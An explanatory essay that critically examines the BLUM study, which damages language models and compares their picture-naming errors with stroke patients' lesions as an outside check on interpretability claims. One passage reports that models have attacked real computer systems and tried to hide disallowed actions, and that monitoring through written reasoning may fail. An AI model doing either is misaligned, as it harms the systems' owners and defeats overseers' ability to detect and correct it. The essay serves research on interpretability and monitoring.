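# Human neuroscience as an outside check on AI interpretability

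## Why the human brain is proposed as an outside check on interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained AI model's behaviour by what happens inside it. It usually produces claims about parts of the model, such as that certain artificial neurons track whether a noun is plural, or that certain stages of processing retrieve facts. Researchers mostly test such claims with further measurements on the same model. Some now propose external validation, which means testing a claim about a model against evidence gathered independently of that model, in this case what neuroscience knows about the human brain. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this idea in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. Most of them work at the University of South Carolina, where several study aphasia, the loss of language ability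 caused by brain damage.

### Layers, units and the claims about them

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of processing stages, called layers, which adjust the numbers based on the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may at first represent both the animal and the club used to hit a ball. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the layers can remove the animal meaning. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

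Vicuna-13B, the language model that Fridriksson and colleagues studied, has 40 layers with 5,120 units in each. A unit is a single artificial neuron, and its activity is one number. Engineers choose the model's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of connection strengths (the weights), so researchers then have to find out what the weights do.

Much of that work uses three methods. One is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activity to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) explains probes with a toy model of three neurons. Suppose their average activity is [0.8, 0, 0.35] when the model processes text about cats in various contexts. The line from zero to that point is the "cat" direction, and new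 activity that lies along it counts as a sign of cats. A successful probe shows that the layer carries the information, but later layers may not use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out.

In ablation, a researcher removes part of a model by setting it to zero or to its average value, then checks what the model can no longer do. Ablation is one kind of perturbation, which means deliberate damage to a model's weights or activity.

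Another difficulty is that one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders address this by rewriting a layer's activity as a few active features from a very long list, in the hope that people can read each feature on its own. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be illusory or play no causal role. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model this way got different results, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

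Three interpretability methods could support the claim that the middle layers of a language model handle word meaning. A probe might read a word's category more accurately from those layers than from the others, ablating them might make the model confuse sheep with goats, and a sparse autoencoder might find features for animals and tools there. Even if all three results supported the claim, it could still be wrong. The middle layers might instead track which words tend to occur together, and "meaning" might be a label that human readers find convenient.

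### The missing outside test

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results look plausible. A dispute from October 2026 illustrates the problem. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that most units in large language models have one main job, and that much of the field, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence to the contrary (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, 2026). Both the earlier reading and the new one rest on the activity of models, and there is no independent record of what the units are for.

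Fridriksson and colleagues make the same complaint with an example from model compression. A model can lose 40% of its layers and keep its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and problem solving. They argue that either the missing layers contributed nothing to language understanding or the exam does not measure it, and that without an outside reference nobody has a principled way to decide which is true.

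The example comes from Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They looked for the block of consecutive layers that changed its input least, measured by the angle between the list of numbers entering the block and the list leaving it. They removed that block, connected the remaining layers and trained the model a little more to repair the join. Models in the Llama-2 family kept their MMLU scores until 45–55% of their layers had been removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and about 20% for the Qwen models. So the 40% figure holds only for the Llama-2 family, which dates from 2023, and not for these other models.

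The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. Gromov and colleagues also tested the shortened Llama-2-70B on school mathematics and common sense, and its scores on both dropped with any amount of cutting. One possible explanation was that the damaged model could no longer write long answers without making mistakes. They checked this by having it reason in writing before each MMLU answer. Its score again held steady over a wide range of cuts, which counts against that explanation. The removed layers apparently did contribute something, and it looked more like reasoning than stored knowledge.

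Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model and retrained it on answers that the intact model had written. The pruned model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4% on tests that require writing an answer. They also removed single layers and asked for just the first token of the answer to sums like (7 + 5) − 6. Without certain middle layers, the model got many of these wrong too, so the removal damaged the arithmetic itself and the errors did not come only from rambling.

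More and better-chosen tests narrowed down what the layers do, without any brain data. But the results cannot show which tests measure language rather than arithmetic or exam technique, and human evidence might help with that narrower question.

Correct labels have become a practical matter, because anyone who monitors a model by its internal activity depends on having labelled that activity correctly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has moved away from its long-term project of fully explaining neural networks and now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people monitor models largely by reading what they write, including their reasoning before an answer, and this may stop working. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude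 models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models when they did.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team's alternative way to validate a method is to test whether it helps with a practical task. This is a kind of outside check that doesn't need neuroscience, but a method can help with a task even when the explanation of why it works is wrong.

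### What kinds of evidence the brain offers

Human evidence comes in three kinds, and they do not support the same conclusions.

The oldest evidence comes from brain damage. A lesion is an area of damaged brain tissue, in this research usually from a stroke, and lesion-symptom mapping relates the location of the damage to the deficits it causes across many patients. If people with damage in one region consistently lose an ability that people with damage elsewhere keep, the region was necessary for that ability. The method goes back to Paul Broca's work in 1861. Modern statistical versions account for more than 60% of the variation in the severity of long-term aphasia from lesion location alone, according to Fridriksson and colleagues. The evidence has limits, though. Neighbouring regions that share a blood supply tend to die together in a stroke, and by the time researchers test a long-term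 patient, other tissue may have taken over some of the damaged region's functions.

Brain imaging, most often functional MRI, follows changes in blood oxygen while healthy people read, listen or look at pictures. Electrical recordings follow the activity of nerve cells far more quickly, within thousandths of a second, through electrodes on the scalp or, in some epilepsy patients, on or inside the brain. Both show that a region is active during a task. Neither shows that the task would fail without it, because a region may merely receive a copy of a signal that other regions use. (Surgeons can also pass a current through implanted electrodes and briefly disturb a patient's speech. That does test necessity, but it is stimulation and not recording.)

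Methods for studying models differ in the same way. A probe, like a brain scan, shows that information is present, while an ablation, like a stroke, shows what fails when a part is lost. Comparing a model's activity with brain scans can therefore show that the two systems carry similar information. To learn whether they depend on similar parts, researchers have to damage the model and compare the effects with those seen in people with brain damage.

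### The argument and its weakest premise

Put as a list, the case for the brain as a check runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers mostly test claims about what a part of a model does with measures taken from the same model, or with benchmarks of their own choosing.
2. Such tests often fail to separate a true claim from a merely convenient one.
3. Neuroscience has worked out a good deal about how the human brain divides up the work of language, without relying on AI models and partly from causal evidence.
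4. A language model should divide up the work in something like the same way, because the brain is the only system known to have language.
5. Researchers can compare the two systems on a common scale, for instance by their errors on the same test.
6. So a match with the brain supports a claim about the model, and a mismatch counts against it.

The first premise seems fair. The second is partly true, since the work on removed layers shows that tests on the model alone can rule things out. The third is only as reliable as the methods of neuroscience. The common scale will exist for some abilities but not others. For example, a language model processes chunks of spelling and never has to assemble a word from speech sounds, so a patient's errors in speech sounds have no obvious counterpart in it.

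The remaining premise, that a language model should be organised like the brain, matters most to the argument and has the least support. Fridriksson and colleagues argue that the brain is the proper ground truth because only human brains genuinely produce and comprehend language, while other systems generate statistically plausible approximations. But whether language models understand anything is disputed. Keller and Eisenmann, for example, reject the argument that a system trained only to predict the next token cannot have real cognition. Either answer is a problem for the premise. If the models do have language, the brain is no longer the only system that has it, and if they only approximate it, there is less reason to expect their internal organisation to resemble the brain's.

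The brain's being the only known example is weak evidence that language models work the same way. For most of history, people were the only known system that could do long division. An electronic calculator gets the same answers in binary, and studying how schoolchildren carry digits would be a poor way to learn how its chip works. Fridriksson and colleagues also give reasons to expect differences between brains and language models. The brain evolved under pressure to communicate in real time, coordinate with others and save energy, and nobody trains a language model for that. They conclude that researchers should test for convergence by experiment and not expect it in advance. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the brain the ground truth.

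The premise still has some support. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which reflects how people categorize things and build sentences. Learning to predict this text well may lead a model to process meaning and grammar partly separately, as human brains seem to. This makes a rough resemblance between models and brains more likely than one between two unrelated machines, but it gives no reason to expect particular layers to correspond to particular brain regions.

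The general objection behind these doubts is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Barez and colleagues note that two AI models can give identical outputs for identical inputs while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. If that can happen between two neural networks, it can certainly happen between a network and a brain. The objection is a problem for any comparison based on test answers, since researchers began to look inside models because behaviour does not show which mechanism produced it.

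Two systems that behave alike when intact may break down in quite different ways when damaged, so a shared pattern of breakdown is better evidence about how they work inside than a shared pattern of success. It still does not show that they use the same mechanism, and Fridriksson and colleagues do not claim that it does.

They answer the objection by saying that a mismatch is informative too. Where the model's failures resemble no human deficit, they write, the model is solving a different problem from the one evolution solved. That may well be worth knowing, but it concerns how far the model resembles a person, and the claim at issue was about the model alone. The middle layers could handle word meaning well in a way that no brain does. A mismatch might also mean that the claim was false, that the test suited people and not models, or that the map of the brain was wrong. If all these explanations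 remain available after the result is in, the comparison cannot fail and therefore doesn't test anything.

The remedy is to say beforehand which result would count against the claim. Fridriksson and colleagues do this for the claim that a model's middle layers handle meaning. If it is true, damage to those layers should produce mostly errors of meaning, like those patients make after damage to the brain's lower language pathway through the temporal lobe. If the damage produces a diffuse mixture of errors that fits no brain region, they say, one should doubt the claim. That doubt is reasonable only to the extent that one already expected the model to resemble the brain.

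### How much a match is worth

Suppose a study does find the predicted match. How much more should anyone believe the claim? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a match if the claim is true ÷ chance of a match if it is false)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a match turns up in 80% of cases where a claim of this kind is true and 60% where it is false. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.33, so a match raises the odds that the claim is true by a third. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely (even odds) would move to odds of 4 to 3, or about 57%. Someone who began at 25% would move to about 31%.

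With the same figures, a mismatch changes confidence more than a match does. Mismatches occur in 20% of the true cases and 40% of the false ones, so a mismatch halves the odds, and the person who began at 50% drops to about 33%. Fridriksson and colleagues are therefore right that mismatches are informative, provided that matches are common when the claim is true, which is again the disputed premise about shared organisation. If true and false claims about a model produced matches equally often, the ratio would be 1, and neither result would change anyone's confidence.

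Repeating the comparison adds evidence slowly. Moving even odds to about 10 to 1 would take eight independent matches of this strength, and comparisons that use the same patients and the same model are not independent. Lowering the rate at which false claims produce a match helps much more. If that rate were only 10%, a single match would multiply the odds by eight and raise a probability of 50% to 89%.

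A 60% match rate for false claims is plausible because brains and models can agree for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. For instance, rare words may trip up both, and damage almost anywhere might produce some errors of meaning. Researchers can find the true rate by running the same comparison where no match should appear: on layers that nobody thinks handle meaning, on patients picked at random, or on an untrained model with the same architecture.

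## Stroke patients as the reference: the Brain-LLM Unified Model

The Brain-LLM Unified Model, or BLUM, is the procedure Fridriksson and colleagues built to put their argument into practice. They damage a language model, give it a clinical language test and count its errors by type. They then enter the counts into formulas that predict where a stroke patient with those errors would have brain damage. The prediction counts as a match if it resembles the real damage in patients who make similar errors.

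### Sorting the errors

The main test is the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which a person names 175 pictures. Clinicians look at the kind of mistake as well as the number. Someone who calls a sheep a goat has chosen the wrong word with roughly the right meaning, while someone who says "sheeb" seems to have found the right word but mispronounced one sound. Fridriksson and colleagues distinguish seven types of response besides correct answers.

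| Type | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | A real word related in meaning | "goat" for sheep |
| Formal | A real word that shares at least half its sounds with the target | "sheep" for sheet |
| Mixed | A real word related in both meaning and sound | "rat" for cat |
| Unrelated | A real word related in neither | "lamp" for sheep |
| Nonword | Not a word, but at least half the sounds or letters are right | "sheeb" for sheep |
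| Neologism | Not a word, and less than half is right | "dorvik" for sheep |
| No response | Silence, or "I don't know" | |

For most purposes, the paper pools formal errors and nonwords as "phonemic" errors, as is common in aphasia research. A speech-language pathologist and a linguist classified the patients' answers by hand, and an automatic system that follows the same rules agreed with them more than 97% of the time.

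The error profile is the share of answers that fall into each type. A patient's profile might be 60% correct, 15% semantic, 5% phonemic and 20% no response. It does not record which pictures the patient got wrong.

The other test has ten items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical assessment. In each item, the patient gives a single word to finish a short sentence or answer a simple question.

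### From damage to errors and back

Researchers begin lesion-symptom mapping by outlining the damaged area on each patient's scan. In the common version that Piai describes in *Lesion-symptom mapping*, they then go through the brain one small cube (voxel) at a time and compare the test scores of patients with and without damage there.

Many of the resulting maps fit Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel's 2007 account of language, in which the brain processes speech along two routes. The ventral stream runs through the middle and lower temporal lobe and connects words with meanings. The dorsal stream runs from the upper temporal lobe to the frontal lobe and helps to turn sounds into speech movements. Damage to the ventral stream should therefore produce mostly semantic errors, and damage to the dorsal stream mostly phonemic ones. Fridriksson and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their patients.

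BLUM needs the opposite direction, from errors to damage. The database holds 410 people with long-term aphasia after a stroke, but the analysis used only 214 of them for naming and 184 for the sentence test. For each of 24 language-related regions in the left hemisphere, Fridriksson and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

predicted damage = a + b₁ × (share of semantic errors) + b₂ × (share of phonemic errors) + …

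Each region has its own a and b values. To check the regressions, the researchers left out one patient at a time, fitted the formulas to everyone else and predicted the left-out patient's damage. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average damage. For naming, the most accurately predicted region was the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres in the dorsal stream, with an R² of 0.26. Three other regions reached 0.21 or 0.22. The same bundle also came first on the sentence test, with 0.21.

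Fridriksson and colleagues call this "moderate-to-high accuracy", which seems generous. Even in the best-predicted region, about three quarters of the variation in damage remained unexplained, so two patients with the same profile can have quite different lesions.

Richer data improve the predictions considerably. *Inverse symptom–lesion mapping in human aphasia* (Newman-Norlund, Warren and colleagues, 2026), presented at the 2026 meeting of the Society for the Neurobiology of Language, predicted brain damage in 296 patients from about 200 measures, including intelligence tests, speech samples and arm strength. The R² for the superior longitudinal fasciculus rose to 0.47, and 16 of 64 regions exceeded 0.3. Visual and memory regions stayed at chance, which suggests that the predictions did not simply track the size of the stroke. But a language model can supply an error profile and little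 else, so BLUM cannot use most of the data that improved these predictions.

A companion poster, *A universal bidirectional model of aphasic behavior and left-hemisphere lesion* (Newman-Norlund, Warren and colleagues, 2026), described a single statistical model that predicts brain damage from behaviour and behaviour from damage. It used ten routine clinical measures and 15 brain regions. In patients it had not been fitted to, the average R² was 0.21 for predicting damage and 0.26 for predicting behaviour. When the researchers predicted damage from behaviour and then behaviour from that predicted damage, the result was close to the original behaviour in 41% of these patients. They had picked the 15 regions because the other poster found them the most predictable in the same 296 people, which probably inflates the figures a little.

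Some error types indicate the location of brain damage more reliably than others. *Neural–behavioral dissociations in cross-task lesion–symptom mapping of naming errors in chronic aphasia* (Warren, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared the naming test with the sentence test. Phonemic and semantic errors were associated with damage to similar regions in both tests, but mixed errors, unrelated errors and neologisms were not. However, a patient's rate of semantic errors on one test only weakly predicted their rate on the other (a correlation of 0.17). A high proportion of semantic errors may therefore depend as much on the choice of test as on the patient.

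### Damaging the language model

For the naming test, Fridriksson and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6, which joins an image-processing network to Vicuna-13B. They gave the sentence test to Vicuna alone. In both cases they damaged one of Vicuna's 40 layers at a time with random noise:

w′ = w × (1 + ε), where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here w is a weight before the damage and w′ is the same weight after it. With σ = 0.1, a typical weight changes by about a tenth of its value. With σ = 1.6, the typical change is larger than the weight, and about 27% of the affected weights change sign. The researchers varied σ, the layer they modified, and the percentage of that layer's units they modified.

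Adding noise is not much like a stroke, which kills a patch of neighbouring tissue. The noise affects units scattered at random through a layer, and the connections still carry signals, though incorrect ones. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) sets weights to zero instead. A practical advantage of noise is that researchers can increase it gradually.

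With light damage, the model answered almost everything correctly. When the noise reached 30–50% of a layer's units, semantic and unrelated errors dominated, and at 60–90% the model increasingly gave no answer. Semantic errors were most common after damage to roughly layers 8 to 20. Layers 1 to 5 withstood damage better than the rest.

Fridriksson and colleagues then discarded profiles with almost no errors, with more than 95% non-responses, or with nearly all errors in one category. They had created 7,200 damaged versions of the model for the sentence test, and 2,228 remained. For naming, 1,987 remained.

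### The comparison and its results

They entered each surviving profile into the regressions fitted on patients to predict the damage in each of the 24 regions. They also averaged the real damage of the five patients whose error profiles were closest to the model's. The score for that version of the model was the correlation, across the 24 regions, between the predicted damage and this average. For comparison, they computed the same correlation for 2,000 random groups of five patients. A version "won" if the correlation for its five matched patients was higher than the random groups' baseline.

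| | Picture naming | Sentence test |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions compared | 1,987 | 2,228 |
| Wins | 1,333 (67.1%) | 1,522 (68.3%) |
| Median gain in correlation | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Mean gain in correlation | 0.013 | 0.071 |

The mean gain for naming was tiny, at 0.013, despite the wins. The median was 0.073, which implies that the losing versions often lost by a lot. If the winners gained 0.10 on average, for example, the losers must have lost about 0.16. Individual results also varied widely. The correlation between predicted and real damage was 0.97 for one naming profile, produced by noise in layer 25, and 0.08 for another, produced by noise in layer 33.

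The p-value for naming does not fit the counts. Fridriksson and colleagues report 5.23 × 10⁻²⁴ as the probability of so many wins if each version had an even chance. For 1,333 wins out of 1,987, the probability is about 10⁻⁵³. The reported value would fit about 1,217 wins, or 61%. The same calculation for the sentence test reproduces their 1.25 × 10⁻⁶⁸, so the naming figure is probably a mistake, and it understates the evidence against an even chance.

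Neither p-value means much, because the calculation treats every damaged version as an independent experiment. Noise of 1.5 and noise of 1.6 in the same units of the same layer will often produce nearly the same errors and so match the same five patients. On the sentence test, which has only ten items, two versions with the same tally of answers give exactly the same comparison, and the calculation counts it twice. If the 1,987 naming versions carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, one per layer, 67% would be 27 wins out of 40, and the p-value would be about 0.02. Nobody knows the effective number of independent versions, but it is surely far below 1,987.

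The winning rate expected by chance may also not be 50%. If the baseline was the average of the random groups and a few of those groups correlated very badly, more than half of all random groups would beat it, so a winning rate somewhat above 50% would be normal.

For the two-stream result, Fridriksson and colleagues ranked the damaged versions by whether their errors were more semantic or more phonemic and took 200 from each end. They then subtracted the average predicted damage in dorsal regions from the average in ventral regions. The result was higher for the semantic group, by 0.027 for naming and 0.056 for sentences. If damage is the share of a region's tissue that is lost, these differences are about 3 and 6 percentage points. They look large only when expressed in standard deviations (1.37 and 3.38), because the predictions vary little.

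### An error profile with no model behind it

The language model contributes only its error profile to this comparison. The regressions, the matched patients and the random groups all come from human data. This raises the question of what result a made-up error profile would produce.

Take four imaginary patients who make only semantic and phonemic errors, with damage in three regions.

| Patient | Semantic share of errors | Ventral damage | Dorsal damage | Insula damage |
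|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| D | 90% | 90% | 10% | 40% |

Write s for the semantic share as a fraction. The best-fitting straight lines are:

- ventral damage = 90% × s
- dorsal damage = 90% × (1 − s)
- insula damage = 50%, whatever s is

We can invent a profile with 80% semantic errors that no patient or language model produced. For this profile, the lines predict 72% ventral damage, 18% dorsal damage and 50% insula damage. The two patients with the closest profiles, C and D, have average damage of 70%, 20% and 50% in those regions. The correlation between the prediction and their average damage is almost exactly 1, far above the average of about 0.01 for all six possible pairs of patients.

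It would also pass the two-stream test. An invented profile with 20% semantic errors gives 18% ventral and 72% dorsal damage, so the semantic profile "maps onto" the ventral stream and the phonemic profile onto the dorsal stream.

A regression estimates roughly the typical damage of patients with a certain kind of error profile. Averaging the damage of the patients with the nearest profiles estimates roughly the same thing, from the same pool of people. So if errors predict damage at all, the two estimates will tend to agree wherever the profile came from.

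Real patients are much messier than these four, and Fridriksson and colleagues maintain that alignment "is not guaranteed by the method". That is literally true, since a third of the damaged versions lost. A profile unlike any patient's could fail because the regression would be extrapolating and the "nearest" patients would not be near. A profile could also fail because patients who make those errors have very varied lesions. The wins may therefore show that the model's error profiles are mostly like those of patients. That is a modest finding, and one could check it without brain scans by measuring the distance between the model's profiles and the patients'.

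The regressions predicted damage better from naming errors than from sentence errors, yet the sentence test gave the larger gains. This doesn't fit the idea that the winning rate reflects only how well the regressions work. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest that sentence completion allows fewer kinds of failure. The model's profiles on that test might also just fall where the patient data are more consistent.

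On the two streams they concede more. They write that the pattern may be "inherited from the training data", meaning the patients. With linear regressions this is close to a certainty. If predicted damage is a weighted sum of error shares in every region, then so is ventral minus dorsal damage:

ventral − dorsal = A + B₁ × (share of semantic errors) + B₂ × (share of phonemic errors) + …

A and the B values come only from the patient data. If semantic errors carry a higher weight than phonemic errors in that data, picking profiles with many semantic errors will normally raise the difference, and picking profiles with many phonemic errors will lower it. The other error types could change this only if they differed a lot between the groups. The reported p-value of 0.00002 is the smallest that 50,000 random shuffles could give, and it gives no further information about how the language model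 works.

### The control that would settle it

Fridriksson and colleagues could run made-up profiles through the same procedure. For each of the 1,987 naming profiles, they would generate one with the same share of correct answers but random shares of the error types, apply the same filter, and count the wins. They should also refit the regressions each time without the five matched patients, so that each prediction is compared with lesions from patients who weren't used to make it.

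If the made-up profiles won about 67% of the time, the original result would not be evidence about the language model. If they won about half the time, the model's errors would share something with patients' errors that random ones lack. The made-up profiles' winning rate is the chance of a match when the claim is false in the odds formula used earlier. A rate of 60% would give a ratio of 0.671 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence.

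A good result on this control would still not show what particular layers do, which is the question interpretability researchers care about. In the test that Fridriksson and colleagues propose for the middle layers, a predicted lesion in the ventral stream would count as support. But a profile full of semantic errors leads almost automatically to a ventral prediction. The evidence about the layers is that damaging them produces semantic errors, and finding that doesn't require the 214 patients. This makes the proposal an ordinary perturbation experiment scored with a clinical test. It can be useful, since clinicians have had decades to refine their error types, but the brain data add no independent check.

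A model played a larger part in an older study. The psychologist Gary Dell and colleagues used a small hand-built model of naming and repeating words. It has three adjustable strengths, for the links between meanings and words, between words and their sounds, and between heard sounds and stored ones. For each of 103 patients, the researchers found the strengths that best explained the patient's errors. They then mapped those strengths, rather than the errors, onto the patients' lesions. A bad model could fail this test, because its strengths might not correspond to any particular place in the brain.

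The equivalent for BLUM would be to find the damaged version whose errors are most similar to each patient's and check whether its layer number predicts the location of the patient's lesion. Shuffling the layer numbers would show how often this happens by chance. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest a step in this direction, and the group's *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026) tries to infer damage from the error profile it caused.

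### Circularity, and a comparison picture by picture

Small models of naming have their own circularity problem, which Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) describe in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. Most researchers think naming a picture involves choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. Researchers inferred these two stages largely from patients' errors, built models with two stages, and then treated the models' success at reproducing the errors as evidence for the stages. The models also had vocabularies of only 30–40 words, and their designers decided which words counted as similar.

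Yang and colleagues argue that LLaVA avoids this circularity because nobody designed it to have two stages. BLUM is circular in a different way, because the same patients supply both the map from errors to lesions and the lesions that confirm it. Using a model that nobody built for the purpose doesn't solve that problem.

Yang and colleagues did improve on BLUM in another way. They point out that a model can match a patient's error proportions exactly while failing on entirely different pictures. So they collected about 37 million picture-naming attempts from damaged versions of LLaVA and tested whether the pictures that produced a given error in the model also produced it in 88 patients. A made-up profile could not be tested this way because it contains no pictures.

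They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the patients put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.50 for correct answers, compared with 0.13 for the undamaged model, and 0.32 for semantic errors. This is evidence that a damaged model and a damaged brain struggle with some of the same words. But the overlap may only reflect that words like "stethoscope" and "microscope" are long and uncommon, which would make them hard for many systems. The comparison doesn't use the locations of the patients' lesions, and it is a better test than BLUM partly because it leaves out the brain map.

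### The missing speech-sound errors

Phonemic errors were much rarer in the damaged model than in patients. Fridriksson and colleagues suggest that the model may handle speech sounds more robustly than people do, or that it may have no sound-assembly stage to damage. The second explanation seems more plausible. Either way, the shortage of these errors weakens the two-stream comparison, because a ranking always has 200 profiles at its phonemic end, even if none contains many such errors.

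Yang and colleagues reasoned that if the model has no stage for assembling speech sounds, the pictures on which it makes sound-based errors should be unrelated to the pictures on which patients make them. This held for formal errors (a correlation of 0.11) and neologisms (0.08). It did not hold for nonwords, where the correlation was 0.35, though they had said in advance that nonwords could go either way. They conclude that nonwords depend on how hard a word's meaning is to retrieve, while formal errors depend on which other words sound similar. If so, BLUM's "phonemic" category combines one error type that behaves like patients' errors with another that doesn't.

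The separation is less clean than they make it sound. They write that correlations for formal errors stayed near zero at every layer, but they also report one of 0.27 for damage to layer 19. With 175 pictures, that would easily pass an ordinary significance test. The correlation isn't zero, though it may be partly luck, since the best of 40 layers will always look somewhat better than it is.

Non-responses look alike in patients and models but probably have different causes. A patient who says nothing is often still trying to find the word. The model's non-responses appeared mostly under extreme damage, when it may have lost the ability to produce text. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge this difference and present their framework's ability to reveal such differences as a strength. But they identified this one from what they knew about the patients and the model, since the error profile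 records both cases as "no response".

### Patents and companies

Fridriksson and a co-author, Jeff Charney, declare ownership interests in NXTLLM and ALLT.AI, two companies that they say hold patents related to BLUM. The patent they cite, *Machine learning to identify locations of brain injury* (Fridriksson and Rorden, 2021), covers predicting the location of a brain injury from behavioural tests. The patent record lists the University of South Carolina as owner. Fridriksson and Newman-Norlund are also inventors on a provisional application for the new method, filed on February 3, 2026. The November study by Yang and colleagues declares no competing interests, although it lists ALLT.AI as an affiliation for both men.

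In September 2025, almost five months before the BLUM study, the press release *ALLT.AI unveils the next generation of Large Language Models* (2025) promised to cut the computing needs of language models "by orders of magnitude" and called the method scientifically proven. The study contains no experiment on making models smaller or reducing their computing needs. Fridriksson and colleagues mention compression only as something for future work to develop.

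The company announced the study in *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026), saying that "the AI failed like a human brain." It cited the two-stream result as further support, noting that nobody had explicitly trained the model on these pathways. But the regressions had learned the pathways from the patients, and the press release left out the researchers' warning about this.

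## From errors back to the damaged layer

Fridriksson and colleagues also propose running BLUM in reverse, by finding the damage to the model that best reproduces a patient's errors. They would count this as a success if patients who have trouble with meaning consistently matched damage to the middle layers, and patients who have trouble with speech sounds matched damage to other layers. The same group attempted this in two studies in July and August 2026, using LLaVA, the picture-naming test and the error profiles of 278 stroke survivors.

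### Fitting each patient by search

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added random noise to one layer at a time. They tested every combination of 40 layers, ten extents of damage (10% to 100% of a layer's units) and ten noise strengths, a total of 4,000 settings. They ran each setting with 50 random seeds, which determined which units received noise, to produce 200,000 damaged models. They then searched these models for the best match to each patient.

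A model matched a patient on an error type if their counts differed by no more than two standard deviations of the natural variation between sessions. The researchers estimated that variation from 156 people who had taken the test twice. The allowance is generous for some error types. For neologisms it was about 23 answers, but the average patient produced only 14, so a model that never produced any would match the average patient.

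The best model matched 97.8% of patients on at least six of the seven categories (correct answers and six error types) and 79.5% on all seven. These percentages fall quickly with less searching.

| Damaged model compared with each patient | Patients matched on at least six categories |
|---|---|
| Best of 200,000 | 97.8% |
| The same setting, median of its 50 seeds | 55.8% |
| Best of five picked at random | 34.9% |
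| One picked at random | 13.4% |

A large search can succeed even when matches are very rare. Suppose only one damaged model in 50,000 happened to match a certain patient. The chance of finding at least one match among 200,000 independent models would be

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^200,000 ≈ 98%

The real models are not independent, and some patients are much easier to match than others. Still, a varied enough collection of error profiles will include one close to almost any patient's, whether or not the system that produced it is organised like a brain.

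Yang and colleagues compared the real profiles with artificial ones generated from the same overall statistics. With five draws from each collection, the real profiles matched 34.9% of patients on six categories and the artificial ones matched 25.8%. This suggests that the model combines error types somewhat as patients do. But the researchers write in the main text that the artificial profiles lacked the correlations between error types, and in the supplement that the profiles kept them, so it is unclear what the difference measures. The artificial profiles also got only five draws, not 200,000. If they too matched about 98% of patients after a full search, we could learn nothing about the model from the 97.8%.

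The search could at least fail to find a match. It did so for six patients, four of whom made mostly formal errors (real words that sound like the target), which the model rarely produces.

Even a good match doesn't show where the damage is. For one patient, the best single match came from damaging 30% of the units in layer 34, but the best setting across seeds was lighter damage to 10% of the units in layer 10, which also matched at least six categories. For the other five patients whose settings the researchers list, these two layers were one to eight apart. The choice of units also made little difference. Damaging only the units that responded most during naming matched 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% for damaging units anywhere in the layer.

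The July results also differ from the BLUM study's on which layers matter. Semantic errors came mainly from damage to layers 17 to 29, rather than layers 8 to 20 as in the BLUM study. The earliest layers, which had been the most robust, were now the most fragile. The model named 20% of pictures correctly after damage to its first layer and 72% after damage to its last. The July study used only strong noise, which may explain some of the difference. But both studies used the same model and the same test, and a claim based on the first that layers 8 to 20 handle meaning would have needed revision five months later.

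### Training a network to work backwards

In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, the group replaced the search with a small neural network that estimates the layer, extent and strength of the damage from the model's behaviour. They damaged LLaVA in 4,840 ways, one for each combination of 40 layers, 11 extents and 11 strengths, then gave each version the naming test and summarised its answers as 166 numerical features. They trained the network on 70% of these cases and tested it on cases it had not seen, comparing its estimates with the damage they had applied.

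One of the 11 extents of damage was 0%, so 440 of the 4,840 "damaged" models had no damage, and no method could recover the layer for those.

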